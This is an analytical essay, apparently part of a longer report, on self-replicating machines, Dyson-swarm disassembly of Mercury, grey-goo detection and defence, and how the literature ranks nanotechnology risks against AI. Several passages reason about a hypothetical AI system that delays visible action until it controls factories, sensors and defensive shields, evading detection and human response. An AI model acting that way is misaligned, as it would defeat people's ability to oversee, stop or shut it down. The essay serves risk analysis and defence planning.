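*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best worked example of planned disassembly on the largest scale. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They proposed getting energy from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and material from Mercury. An unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who reviewed Freitas's paper, inspired this part of the plan.

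The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machinery that digs up rock and launches it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the machinery can launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight arrives as usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that half of the material is good enough for collectors. They allow five years to process each load and put it into orbit.

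The first five-year cycle works out as follows:

- Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the panels supply 3 × 10⁹ watts.
- A tenth of that is 3 × 10⁸ watts. At 9 million joules per kilogram, it lifts 33 kg a second.
- In five years this comes to about 5.3 × 10⁹ kg, half of it usable.
- Each square metre of collector weighs 3.92 kg, so the usable half makes about 670 square kilometres.

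One cycle therefore multiplies the collecting area about 670 times, which is more than nine doublings. In under three days, a collector gathers as much energy as was spent launching and processing its material, so the schedule depends mostly on the five-year delay. The swarm needs about 55 doublings to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation completes them in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules in total.

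The calculation leaves out waste heat on Mercury. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out that if the Sun's whole output went to Mercury and turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. No known material stays solid above roughly 4,000 K. If half the power does the lifting and the other half becomes heat, the time needed depends on how hot the surface may get:

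| Surface temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|
| 4,000 K | About 50 years |
| 3,000 K | About 170 years |
| 2,000 K, where rock and iron melt | About 850 years |
| 1,000 K | About 14,000 years |

These times would be about nine times longer if only a tenth of the power went into lifting material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. The objection rules out the 31-year estimate but is less decisive against the swarm itself. Thequantummilkman suggests making the collectors thinner and mining asteroids, which can shed heat more easily because they are spread out. Surrounding the Sun with an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention, would take about 3 × 10²⁰ kg, a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt. One of the two now prefers such very light collectors and thinks the largest asteroids would provide enough material.

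### Is Earth a good quarry?

For a project on that scale, lifeless bodies such as Mercury are much better sources of material than Earth. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about 63 million joules, seven times as much as on Mercury, and Earth's atmosphere makes launching harder. Mercury also has more than sixty million times the mass of all living matter. Collectors made mostly of iron would need little of the carbon in forests.

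Earth has the advantage at first because it already has factories, power stations and chip plants, and any system that people build will probably start there. Mining elsewhere would require launching equipment for a long time before it yielded anything. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* proposes a swarm of billions of satellites around Mars and estimates that it would take up to fifty years to generate as much power as humanity used in 2019. If Earth's industry doubled every year in the meantime, its waste heat would raise the planet's surface past the boiling point of water decades earlier.

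The damage to the biosphere therefore depends heavily on when the system moves its growth into space. Based on the warming table, industrial heat would warm the Earth by about 0.4 °C if the system moved after five doublings, and by about 40 °C if it waited for twelve. A system that didn't care about living things could still move early if it expected to grow faster in space, where heat was easier to shed.

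Soares warns in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a finished swarm could still freeze whatever the factories had spared. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, Earth would lose less than one per cent of its sunlight until about four years before the swarm was finished. Unless the system left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the last few doublings would block the rest, and the surface would freeze within months.

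## What planning changes for detection and defence

An industry that warmed the whole planet by several degrees would be hard to miss. Freitas argued in 2000 that heat would also reveal microscopic replicators early enough for people to stop them. His argument is fairly good for machines that copy themselves blindly. It is weaker when a planner directs the replication, and it fails if the planner already controls whatever people would use to respond.

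### Heat as an alarm

According to Freitas, fast conversion would produce hot spots that satellites could detect. Conversion slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months, and he put that warming near the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements. Even slower replicators might escape thermal monitoring, but they would need many years, during which plants would partly regrow and people could still find the machines by sampling soil, water and air. He concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to permit early detection.

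Correcting his overestimate of the waste heat cuts the 20 months to about three. Three months' warning would be useful to people who already had defences in place, but it would leave very little time to invent them.

Freitas also estimated how small a population of replicators instruments could detect. On the sea floor, about 20,000 tonnes worldwide would warm the bottom water enough for the instruments of the time to register it. By then the replicators would have used no more than a billionth of the carbon available to them. But a billionfold increase takes only thirty doublings, or about eight hours at the 1,000-second copying time he assumed there. The real warning would be longer because a shortage of energy would slow sea-floor machines a great deal, and most of the warning would come from that slowdown, with little from early detection.

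The warning is also short for airborne replicators. Instruments can detect a 1 per cent drop in sunlight, but the fastest machines he considered would go from blocking 1 per cent to blocking nearly everything in about three and a half hours. He proposes a fleet of tiny flying machines that do not copy themselves, each carrying a piece of extremely fine net. About 88,000 tonnes of them, launched from a million sites, could filter the whole atmosphere in a day, but only if they had been built beforehand. The sky would go dark before the first sweep ended, but plants can survive a few dark days, and the replicators would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another.

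A replicator that can plan is harder to defend against than a blind one because it can choose to replicate slowly, giving off less heat, and can change its design when defenders find a weakness. A blind replicator stays the same when people begin to destroy it, so a method that works on one machine should work on nearly all of them.

### Three advantages for defenders

Freitas also considered deliberate attacks, in which the machines multiply first and start destroying only later. He thinks defenders would have three advantages during the growth phase, "assuming technological equivalence". The first is preparation, since defenders can make and position overwhelming numbers of machines in advance. The second is efficiency, because the attacking machines have to copy themselves and avoid destruction at the same time, while the defending machines only have to attack them. The third is leverage,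 because disabling a complex machine usually takes less material, energy and time than building one, just as a small missile can sink a large ship. Disabling a replicator should also give off less heat than letting it make another copy.

He gives a condition for stopping the attackers' growth:

defender mass ≥ (time to disable ÷ replication time) × attacker mass

The time to disable a replicator includes the time a defender needs to find it. Suppose each replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and a defender of the same size can find and disable one in 10 seconds. In 1,000 seconds, each replicator adds one copy and each defender disables 100 replicators. One tonne of defenders can therefore hold 100 tonnes of replicators steady, and more defenders would make the replicator population shrink.

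Under this condition, even a short delay greatly increases the mass of defenders needed. Unopposed replicators double every 1,000 seconds, while defenders that do not copy themselves stay at one tonne. If the defenders arrive ten doublings late, less than three hours, they need 1,024 tonnes to do the same job.

Planning matters because it can change the time to disable. With blind replicators, that time depends mainly on the machines and their surroundings, and defenders can work on reducing it without any countermove, whereas a planner can work on increasing it. If a redesign raised it from 10 seconds to 10,000 seconds, holding 100 tonnes of replicators steady would take 1,000 tonnes of defensive machines instead of one tonne. The defenders would then have to improve their machines. Jacobstein (2006) says in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that this might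 become a "predator-prey" cycle.

Freitas thinks that once the attacking machines stop copying themselves and start destroying, only advance preparation remains fully effective. By then the machines can put all their effort into destruction, and it is too late for defenders to interrupt their replication. He therefore wants defenders to find the machines during the growth phase, which requires a great deal of surveillance. As an illustration, he calculates that examining every living cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year would require about 10²¹ microscopic monitors. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations, but they would have to work inside every plant and animal on the planet.

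### Is the weapon easier to build than the shield?

Drexler used the term "active shield" for a standing defence of sensors and machines that finds and disables dangerous replicators. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an active shield. If so, there would probably be a period when the weapon existed and the defence did not. Regulation during that period would be hard because replicators, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare isotopes or large, easily identified factories.

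A shield that could stop a terrorist might still not prevent war between states. Bostrom cites an argument that molecular manufacturing would give rival states strong reasons to keep adding weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. He adds that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

Freitas and Bostrom seem to disagree about whether attack or defence is easier, mostly because they compare different things. Freitas's leverage argument compares one machine with another, and disabling a machine is easier than building one. Bostrom compares the development of whole systems. An attacker needs one design that works somewhere, whereas a shield has to recognise designs nobody has seen, cover the planet and leave ordinary living things alone. Both could be right, in which case defenders gain their advantages only after completing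 the larger project of developing the shield. In his 2006 essay, Freitas accepts that effective countermeasures "will require significant effort to develop and deploy".

*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), gives a reason to complete a defensive shield early. It describes a staged process in which replicators spread widely before they multiply on a large scale. Travel then no longer limits the speed of destruction, and the damage begins almost everywhere at once, with little visible warning. An ordinary laboratory accident would not unfold this way, because something has to delay the multiplication and then trigger it. A shield would have to recognise dangerous copying at very low concentrations, before it had done any obvious harm.

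Kurzweil finds some reassurance in the history of computer viruses. People feared at first that viruses would eventually destroy the networks they infected, but defences developed piece by piece, in an almost unregulated industry, and kept the damage to a small fraction of what computers are worth to their users. He expects people to respond far more seriously to replicators that can kill. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because antivirus companies learned from a great many infections that the network survived, while a shield for the biosphere might have to work the first time.

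Freitas and Kurzweil also differ on whether the defenders would need to copy themselves. Kurzweil quotes a proposal from Freitas for a surveillance system backed by fixed nanofactories, built in advance, that could make large numbers of defenders when a threat appeared. Neither the factories nor the defenders would replicate. Kurzweil agrees that this would be enough at first, but he expects that defenders will eventually have to copy themselves on the spot. His case is stronger if the response is late, since a factory with constant output eventually falls behind anything that keeps doubling. But the defence would then consist of free-living replicators, the kind of machine it is supposed to prevent.

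### A shield that attacks the biosphere

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in his Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that any active shield would be too dangerous to build. He thought nothing could prevent it from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere, much as a person's immune system can attack healthy tissue. He thought the same of shields against dangerous robots and engineered organisms, because the shields' side effects would be at least as bad as the original threat.

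Joy instead proposed relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He accepted that inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, because private companies would do most of the research and would want to keep it secret.

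Kurzweil replied that nobody would choose to live without an immune system just because autoimmune diseases exist. This reply is weak because there is only one biosphere to test a shield on. When an immune system kills someone, by contrast, other people survive, and natural selection has had millions of years to remove the worst designs.

The argument against relinquishment is better. A ban that stopped 99.99 per cent of developers would still leave the others free to continue. Freitas expects a general ban to fail, and expects it to stop first the responsible groups who might have built defences, so that anyone who ignored it could attack without opposition. In a Foresight Institute press release, Ralph Merkle similarly argued for a vigorous programme of open research, partly to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes. Jacobstein writes that violations of the Biological Weapons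 Convention, Joy's model for relinquishment, were under way "on a massive scale even before the ink was dry".

Freitas and Joy disagree less than they seem to. Freitas wants a legal ban on the most dangerous kinds of molecular manufacturing while safer kinds go ahead. He quotes Joy as saying in 2003 that people should "give the good guys a head start", and presents this as an admission. Joy does concede there that somebody will develop the technology, but the remark does not answer his objection to the shield, which he had called "outlandishly dangerous" in an earlier reply to Freitas.

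A capable machine system makes that objection more serious. Jacobstein concedes that sophisticated technologists could compromise a shield and program it to attack itself. A machine system that took over a finished shield would gain microscopic machines in every ecosystem and the factories for making more, and people would also lose their defence. The system might not have to develop its own replicators. The design Freitas proposed, with fixed factories and defenders that cannot copy themselves, would be less useful to it, which is a good reason to prefer that design even if it responds more slowly.

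### Somebody has to answer the alarm

Everyone in this dispute assumes that somebody remains able to act. Freitas relies on "policing authorities" to send out the defenders, and Joy relies on inspectors to check that laboratories have given up forbidden work. Bostrom wants someone to keep the technology out of the wrong hands until a shield is ready.

Some of the arguments also depend on the defenders being at least as capable as their opponent. Freitas's three advantages require both sides to have equivalent technology. Jacobstein expects that treaty compliance could become easier to check, but mainly where the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect. Kurzweil says his defensive measures would be "inadequate" against dangerous strong AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. "Always" is too strong, since even a very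 intelligent system needs materials, energy and time, and people may be able to withhold them. Kurzweil's argument is still a good reason not to rely on a shield as the last line of defence.

Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence as a separate danger from nanotechnology. He describes a system that annihilates humanity if its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. A satellite warning would be of little use against a system with that power.

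Detection can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on when disassembly begins. If a system began to take forests apart while people still controlled most of the world's factories and weapons, it would resemble a very capable human attacker, and a large prepared defence might stop it. Starting early would alert people to the need for that defence, so the system would have a reason to wait. If it waited until it held effectively all power, its waste heat would still be just as visible, but it would control the sensors and the defending machines, and it would no longer need to work slowly or in secret.

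Ordinary-sized industry would be hard to recognise as a threat, even though anyone could see the new mines, factories and power stations. For years they would add little warming and look like ordinary economic growth, and many people would profit from them. Infrared satellites could show where the factories were, but not who or what would control them later.

Safeguards against self-directed disassembly have to work before the system is able to ignore them. They have to shape its goals, limit the laboratories and factories it can direct, or preserve people's ability to shut it down. Kurzweil's main proposal is to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, so that future machines will reflect those values. He admits that this is vague, and it gives engineers almost nothing to act on, but it is aimed at the right stage, before the machines can ignore safeguards.

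### Which danger each measure would reduce

Freitas's paper recommends an immediate international moratorium on artificial free-living replicators, continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface from satellites, and a long-term programme of defensive research. The Foresight guidelines add rules about how to build replicators and who should have the equipment.

| Measure | Effect on grey goo | Effect on self-directed disassembly |
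|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on free-living artificial replicators | Large, since nobody can lose control of a machine that nobody has built | Small: it denies the system a ready-made design, but the system need not obey it |
| Infrared monitoring | Large, if defenders can respond within hours or days | Some while people can still respond, and none afterwards |
| Defensive research | Large | Mixed: it could help people resist an early attempt, but the system could also use the results |
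| Controls built into each replicator | Large | Almost none, because the system would choose its own designs |
| Limits on who gets manufacturing equipment | Moderate | Possibly large, while people can enforce them |

The moratorium has two exceptions that make more sense for preventing accidents than for stopping a planner. Freitas leaves out purely biological replicators, arguing that existing rules for recombinant DNA already cover them. But altered cells are probably the easier starting point for a machine system, and those rules work only when they are followed. Scientists' later call for restraint on mirror bacteria covers part of this gap. Freitas also exempts software simulations as essential preparatory work. A simulation cannot escape into the environment, but it would let a system do much of its design work without building anything.

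The monitoring would keep an inventory of living matter and find fast-growing hot spots. Freitas suggested that it could begin as an extension of satellite programmes such as NASA's Earth Observing System. Later it would include direct sampling on land, at sea and in the air. The defensive research would include ways for a defending machine to tell friend from foe, the ability a shield would most need to avoid Joy's autoimmune problem.

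The central rule of the Foresight guidelines, as Freitas and Merkle give it, is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Grey goo could hardly happen if every developer followed this rule successfully. Kurzweil supports the rule but wants exceptions for a planetary shield and for probes that explore other planetary systems. The shield would put self-copying machines throughout the environment, which would remove much of the rule's protection.

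Two less prominent rules are more relevant to a machine system. One restricts molecular manufacturing equipment, whenever possible, to responsible actors who have agreed to the guidelines, and the other requires replicating systems to produce audit trails. The rules were written with people and companies in mind, but a company could apply them to its AI by refusing to give it unsupervised control of a nanofactory and by keeping production records that the AI could not alter. These precautions would have to hold against what Jacobstein calls a "sophisticated and determined adversary", who he thinks could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

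### What anyone has adopted

The guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and had reached a sixth draft by April 2006. That draft is mostly scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein, who wrote it, says that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it hard to get organisations to accept the guidelines. The participants as a group did not endorse any particular treaty. At a workshop in May 2000, Joy suggested, among other things, that developers should have to carry insurance.

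Zyvex was the first company to support the principles, in June 2000. Its endorsement is weak evidence of wider acceptance, because Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, both worked there.

The guidelines had some influence on American law. In 2003, people connected with the Foresight Institute and Zyvex advised on the wording of a nanotechnology bill in the House of Representatives, and an amendment to the bill drew on the guidelines. The final law, in Title 15 of the US Code, orders a study of molecular self-assembly and a one-time study of the need for standards or strategies on responsible development. The second study's subjects include self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release in natural environments, defensive technologies, and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. Freitas and Merkle later complained, mistakenly, that the law asked only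 for the study of self-assembly.

The law requires a study of these matters but does not restrict research. The resulting review, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), focused its analysis of responsible development on current research into environmental, health and safety effects, such as whether inhaled nanoparticles are toxic to animals.

No country appears to have adopted the immediate moratorium that Freitas called for in 2000, or to run a monitoring system designed to find replicators. The lack of a ban has done no harm so far, because nobody has built a non-biological replicator that can survive in the wild. A ban would be easier to agree on now than later, since no company or army would yet have to give up a product or weapon.

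## How the literature ranks the two risks

People who compare the dangers of nanotechnology nearly always rank deliberate harm above accidents, but most of them have human attackers in mind. When they consider a machine system acting on its own plans, they usually class it under artificial intelligence instead. The best-known rankings therefore place accidental grey goo low and don't list self-directed disassembly separately.

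### Bostrom's list

The 2002 paper in which Bostrom compared replicators with active shields is mainly a catalogue of existential risks. He defines these as risks that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He calls one group "bangs", meaning fairly sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that cause extinction.

Bostrom lists eleven "bangs" (sudden extinction disasters) and tries to put the most probable first. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is at the top, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered disease. Accidental grey goo is sixth, well ahead of asteroid impacts.

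Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) ranks deliberate misuse first because one malicious person with mature nanotechnology might be able to cause extinction, and because the weapon seemed easier to develop than a defence. It ranks grey goo lower because careful engineers could prevent such an accident with the usual safeguards, which would not stop someone who wanted the disaster to happen.

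The entry on superintelligence, two places above grey goo, is closest to deliberate, self-directed disassembly. Bostrom worries that people might give a system the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, which resembles Minsky's, a system asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom offers the order mainly as a starting point for discussion. He gives no probability for any single bang, so his first risk could be twice or a thousand times as likely as his sixth. His only overall figure is a subjective judgement that it would be misguided to put the chance of some existential disaster below 25 per cent. Flawed superintelligence also appears among the futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves very little of value, so it worried him more than its place among the bangs suggests.

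He also warned about "good-story bias", the tendency to find a disaster plausible because it would make a good film. Films often show heroes defeating an army of robots but rarely show humanity going extinct without warning. He thought that extermination in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely, although the scenario was familiar from the media.

### The Oxford survey

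In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that Bostrom directed, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. The organisers asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the median answers, including these:

| Cause of death | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
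|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction was ten times as high for nanotechnology weapons as for a nanotechnology accident. The ratio was the same for a billion deaths, but fell to five for a million. The median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI equalled that for the weapons, although respondents thought AI was much less likely to kill a million people.

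Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents. In its listing for the conference (2008), the Oxford Martin School mentions leading experts on different risks and scholars from many disciplines, and Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts. A participant in a later online discussion said that most attendees were not AI specialists but worked on subjects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and cost-benefit analysis. Another participant added that people who choose to attend a conference on catastrophe probably think catastrophe is more likely than others do.

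The medians do not fit together well. The median for extinction is higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars, even though deaths from a nanotechnology weapon used in a war should count towards "all wars". This would make sense if respondents expected much of the danger to come from terrorists or lone attackers. It could also result from taking medians separately for each question. Taken literally, the medians also imply that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everybody, whereas a nanotechnology weapon that killed a billion would kill everybody only half the time.

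Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have meant zero by a blank, which would make the medians too high. They also suspect unpacking bias, in which people give a higher total when a danger is divided into separate items, and the availability heuristic, in which people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. Sandberg's blog post about the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), lists nanoweapons and superintelligence among the participants' top concerns, along with bioweapons and disasters nobody has thought of. He adds that when people are asked for likelihoods, politics can affect their answers and they can confuse probability with concern.

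Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2024) supports this caution. Of the 66 sources they examined, 45 per cent relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that discussed AI. They rate individual opinions, such as Bostrom's 25 per cent, as low to medium for rigour and very low for handling of uncertainty. They rate simple surveys slightly higher on both. Averaging many opinions works best when people judge independently, which is hard to ensure when they fill in the survey at the same conference.

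The direction of the gap between weapons and accidents is probably more reliable than its size, because respondents who were too gloomy about nanotechnology in general would have overestimated both. But the survey included no question about machines taking the biosphere apart, whether by accident or on purpose.

### War before replicators

Phoenix and Mike Treder reached a similar ranking by a different method in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, their chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They asked what molecular manufacturing would let people do and which of those things could become catastrophic. Ecophagy is the last of the six dangers they discuss. They think two stand out, a global war fought with nanotechnology weapons and domination by governments that have the technology. They consider the probability of one or both before 2100 "to be high".

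Their argument that nanofactories could lead to war resembles the one Bostrom cited about arms races and first strikes. A nanofactory could be tiny, easy to smuggle and able to build more nanofactories, so countries could not be sure what their rivals had, and a lead of a few months might be decisive. Nanofactories could also reduce trade in physical goods, which would weaken one reason for countries to stay at peace.

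Replicators are a poor weapon by comparison. Phoenix and Treder see no apparent commercial value in them, no significant military value and only limited value for terrorists. They name hobbyists, apocalyptic sects and blackmailers as the people who might build them anyway. They think cleaning up an outbreak might be impossible even with molecular manufacturing, and that nobody can yet rule out a global catastrophe. They rank grey goo low because few people would have a use for it, even though its effects could be as bad as those of any other risk on their list.

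In their chapter, Phoenix and Treder wrote that a large programme starting around 2010 might produce a working technology before 2020, and they found a delay until 2040 or 2050 implausible. No such programme took place, so the first forecast was never properly tested. Still, nobody had built a nanofactory by December 2026, which is a reason to doubt the high probability they gave to a nanotechnology war this century.

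Phoenix repeated much of this ranking six years later in an interview for the Open Philanthropy Project, recorded in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). He did not think grey goo was the main threat, because making it would serve no practical purpose and other dangers would arrive well before it became realistic. He worried most about new weapons that self-copying factories could produce at an exponential rate, such as mosquito-like machines carrying a deadly substance.

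Phoenix nevertheless thought it likely that somebody would eventually try to make grey goo. In this report's terms, that would be a human attack or a reckless experiment, and its likelihood would depend on how many people could get the equipment. He had also come to prefer that an open community of hobbyists and academics develop the technology, rather than a secret government programme, because he thought gradual, public progress was less likely to start a war. He and Treder had thought that hobbyists, among others, might build replicators, so the change suggests that he feared war much more than grey goo.

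Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, asked whether molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm overall. They wrote its value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. Umbrello and Baum try to work out whether each is positive or negative and which are largest, without assigning numbers. They tentatively conclude that the benefits may be greater, mainly because the technology could do so much to limit climate change, but they warn that further study could easily reverse this.

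One assessment includes grey goo in X, its term for everything else, but sets it aside as too unlikely to matter, because few people want to destroy all life and those few are unlikely to have the necessary skills. The main harms it identifies are violence by terrorists and rogue states, and faster AI development.

Their reason for dismissing grey goo is good as long as only people can decide to make it. It doesn't apply to an AI system that seeks carbon or land, because such a system need not aim to destroy life and might have more than enough skill. The sum also leaves out interactions between its terms, as Umbrello and Baum acknowledge. An AI system using molecular manufacturing to take apart the biosphere would be an interaction between A, ε and X, and it could be the largest harm of all even though it doesn't appear in any single term.

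### Whose decision counts as deliberate

These works use very different methods, but people nearly always make the decision in the cases they treat as deliberate.

| Work | Method | The deliberate danger | Accidental grey goo | A machine's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One author's rough order | A malicious person, terrorists or rival states | Sixth of eleven | Fourth, under superintelligence |
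| Sandberg and Bostrom | Medians of participants' guesses | Weapons, with no user specified | 0.5% for extinction, with all other nanotechnology accidents | Part of the 5% for superintelligent AI |
| *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* | Argument from what the technology could do | States, sects, hobbyists and blackmailers | No risk from ordinary manufacturing | A reference to another chapter |
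| GiveWell | An interview with one specialist | Governments, or somebody who sets out to make grey goo | Not discussed separately | Not discussed |
| Umbrello and Baum | An assessment of each sector without numbers | Terrorists and rogue states | Too unlikely to matter | A separate sector, concerned with how fast AI improves |

Phoenix and Treder say that deliberate destruction of the environment on a global scale would probably happen only as a side effect of war. They are thinking of people, who would have little to gain from destroying their own surroundings. A machine system that did not need those surroundings would not have that reason to preserve them. Phoenix and Drexler, also writing about human abusers, had argued in 2004 that deliberate abuse deserved more attention than runaway accidents.

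The survey does not show that self-directed disassembly is ten times as likely as grey goo. The median for weapons depends on human malice and rivalry, and the median for superintelligent AI covers every way such a system might kill people, many of which would not involve disassembling the biosphere.

### The move into writing on AI

Early work on nanotechnology risk included machines that decide for themselves to destroy the biosphere, but this soon became a separate subject. Bostrom's 2002 list of risks included both nanotechnology and superintelligence. Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered them in separate chapters. Yudkowsky's chapter is about AI systems with badly chosen goals, which might use molecular nanotechnology. Phoenix and Treder's chapter is about how people might use the technology, and it mentions artificial minds with unwisely specified goals in only one sentence,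 referring readers to Yudkowsky.

Writers on AI also disagreed about which technology it would be safer to develop first. Bostrom wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Umbrello and Baum replied that a later version of this argument assumes nanotechnology is harmful on balance, which is the question they set out to examine. But they accepted that nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous by providing faster computers, because an AI that improved more quickly would leave people less time to train it to behave well.

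Whether molecular manufacturing or superintelligence arrives first also affects which kind of replicator disaster is most likely. If molecular manufacturing came first, people would control it for some years, and attacks and accidents would be the main concern. If superintelligence came first, it might design the first replicators itself. With good goals, it could then help prevent both attacks and accidents, but with bad goals, it could make self-directed disassembly the main danger. Bostrom's preference for superintelligence first therefore depends on people being able to give it good goals.

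The vocabulary also changed. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky in September 2021 and reports no results for it in Google Scholar. The chemistry behind the phrase was Drexler's, but by this time the scenarios usually had an AI building the replicators. One online commentator wrote that if the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good, had existed in the 1990s, it would have ranked grey goo and nanotechnology wars high among existential risks. But by the 2020s, its members rarely worried about them.

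Freitas wrote about accidents and human malice, but by 2025 the concern had moved to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite his ecophagy paper in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, where replicators are one item in a long list of things a superintelligence might build.

This history makes the numbers hard to compare. The 2008 medians are for the chance of a disaster before 2100, whereas recent estimates are often conditional on an AI takeover having happened. Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover would match the survey's 5 per cent only if a takeover had a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2100 and AI could cause extinction in no other way.

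### Does grey goo need intelligence?

One online writer has argued that the danger from self-copying machines comes down to the danger from AI. The writer first lists a machine's parts, much like the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's five abilities, ending with a decision-making process. According to the writer, a machine with very simple instructions could be a nuisance, but people could pick it up and scrap it.

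The writer imagines a machine instructed to move one kilometre west, copy itself and repeat. A cosmic ray deletes the "k" in "km", and the machine's descendants form a line one metre apart. Another machine has a faulty compass and leads its descendants north. Mutations like these could eventually lead to intelligence, as they did in animals. On this view, the machines could threaten humanity's existence only once they were intelligent, because they would have to outsmart a society defending itself. But intelligent machines with the wrong aims are an AI problem, so a solution to that problem would work for them too. The writer also expects dangerous AI to arrive before dangerous nanotechnology.

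Several readers replied that replicators could be simple and still be deadly. One pointed out that a replicator need not digest everything, since one that used only carbon dioxide and water would find both almost everywhere. An airborne "mould" that removed all the carbon dioxide from the air could freeze the planet. Another reader thought that a modified bacterium could do something similar, and cited the Azolla event, in which floating ferns in the Arctic are thought to have absorbed a great deal of carbon dioxide about 49 million years ago. The ferns took hundreds of thousands of years to do this, which makes the example less alarming.

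In the best reply, a reader compares replicators with computer viruses. A virus may contain one fixed string of text that it enters into every box it finds. The virus is not intelligent, but its designer thought hard about where the string would work. Similarly, somebody could design an ant-like machine that copied itself every hour from wood, plastic or flesh, hid in dark corners, had a poisonous bite and occasionally built a drone to carry copies elsewhere. It would only have to follow its instructions. The reader added that defenders could lose within days if they had prepared nothing.

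The original writer conceded that simple replicators could cause a catastrophe but doubted that they could kill everyone without outwitting human defences. That doubt is reasonable for a slow or visible replicator but much weaker for a fast one that people notice late, because they would not yet have built a defence for it to outwit.

The argument confuses the intelligence needed to design a replicator with the intelligence of the replicator itself. Designing one that could destroy the biosphere probably requires intelligence, but the replicator need not have any, and the designer could be a person. In that case, solving the AI problem would not be enough. Researchers could train an AI system to refuse a harmful order, but they could not train a mechanical ant to do so, because it has no judgement. The argument about priorities is stronger. If capable AI systems arrive first and do most of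 the world's engineering, controlling what they design and build would also remove much of the danger from replicators.

### Where accident and intent overlap

Bostrom concedes that the line between accidental and deliberate harm can blur. In principle, engineers could make a species-destroying accident extremely improbable, but they might not get the chance. He compares nanotechnology with nuclear power: a reactor cannot destroy the planet, but the same science led to large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which carry a risk of accidental war. Phoenix and Treder likewise think there is a considerable chance that somebody will build devastating weapons and release them by accident, possibly through automated systems that react too readily.

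This matters for the rankings because it makes the chance of an accident depend on the chance of an arms race. Once an army has free-living replicators in storage, only its locks and procedures prevent an accident, and the usual reassurance about grey goo, that nobody has a reason to build such a replicator, no longer applies. If ten states kept these weapons and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of releasing them by mistake, the chance of at least one release in fifty years would be about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that accidents need not stay far less likely than attacks. The replicators would also be harder to stop than a faulty industrial product, because their designers would have expected an enemy to try.

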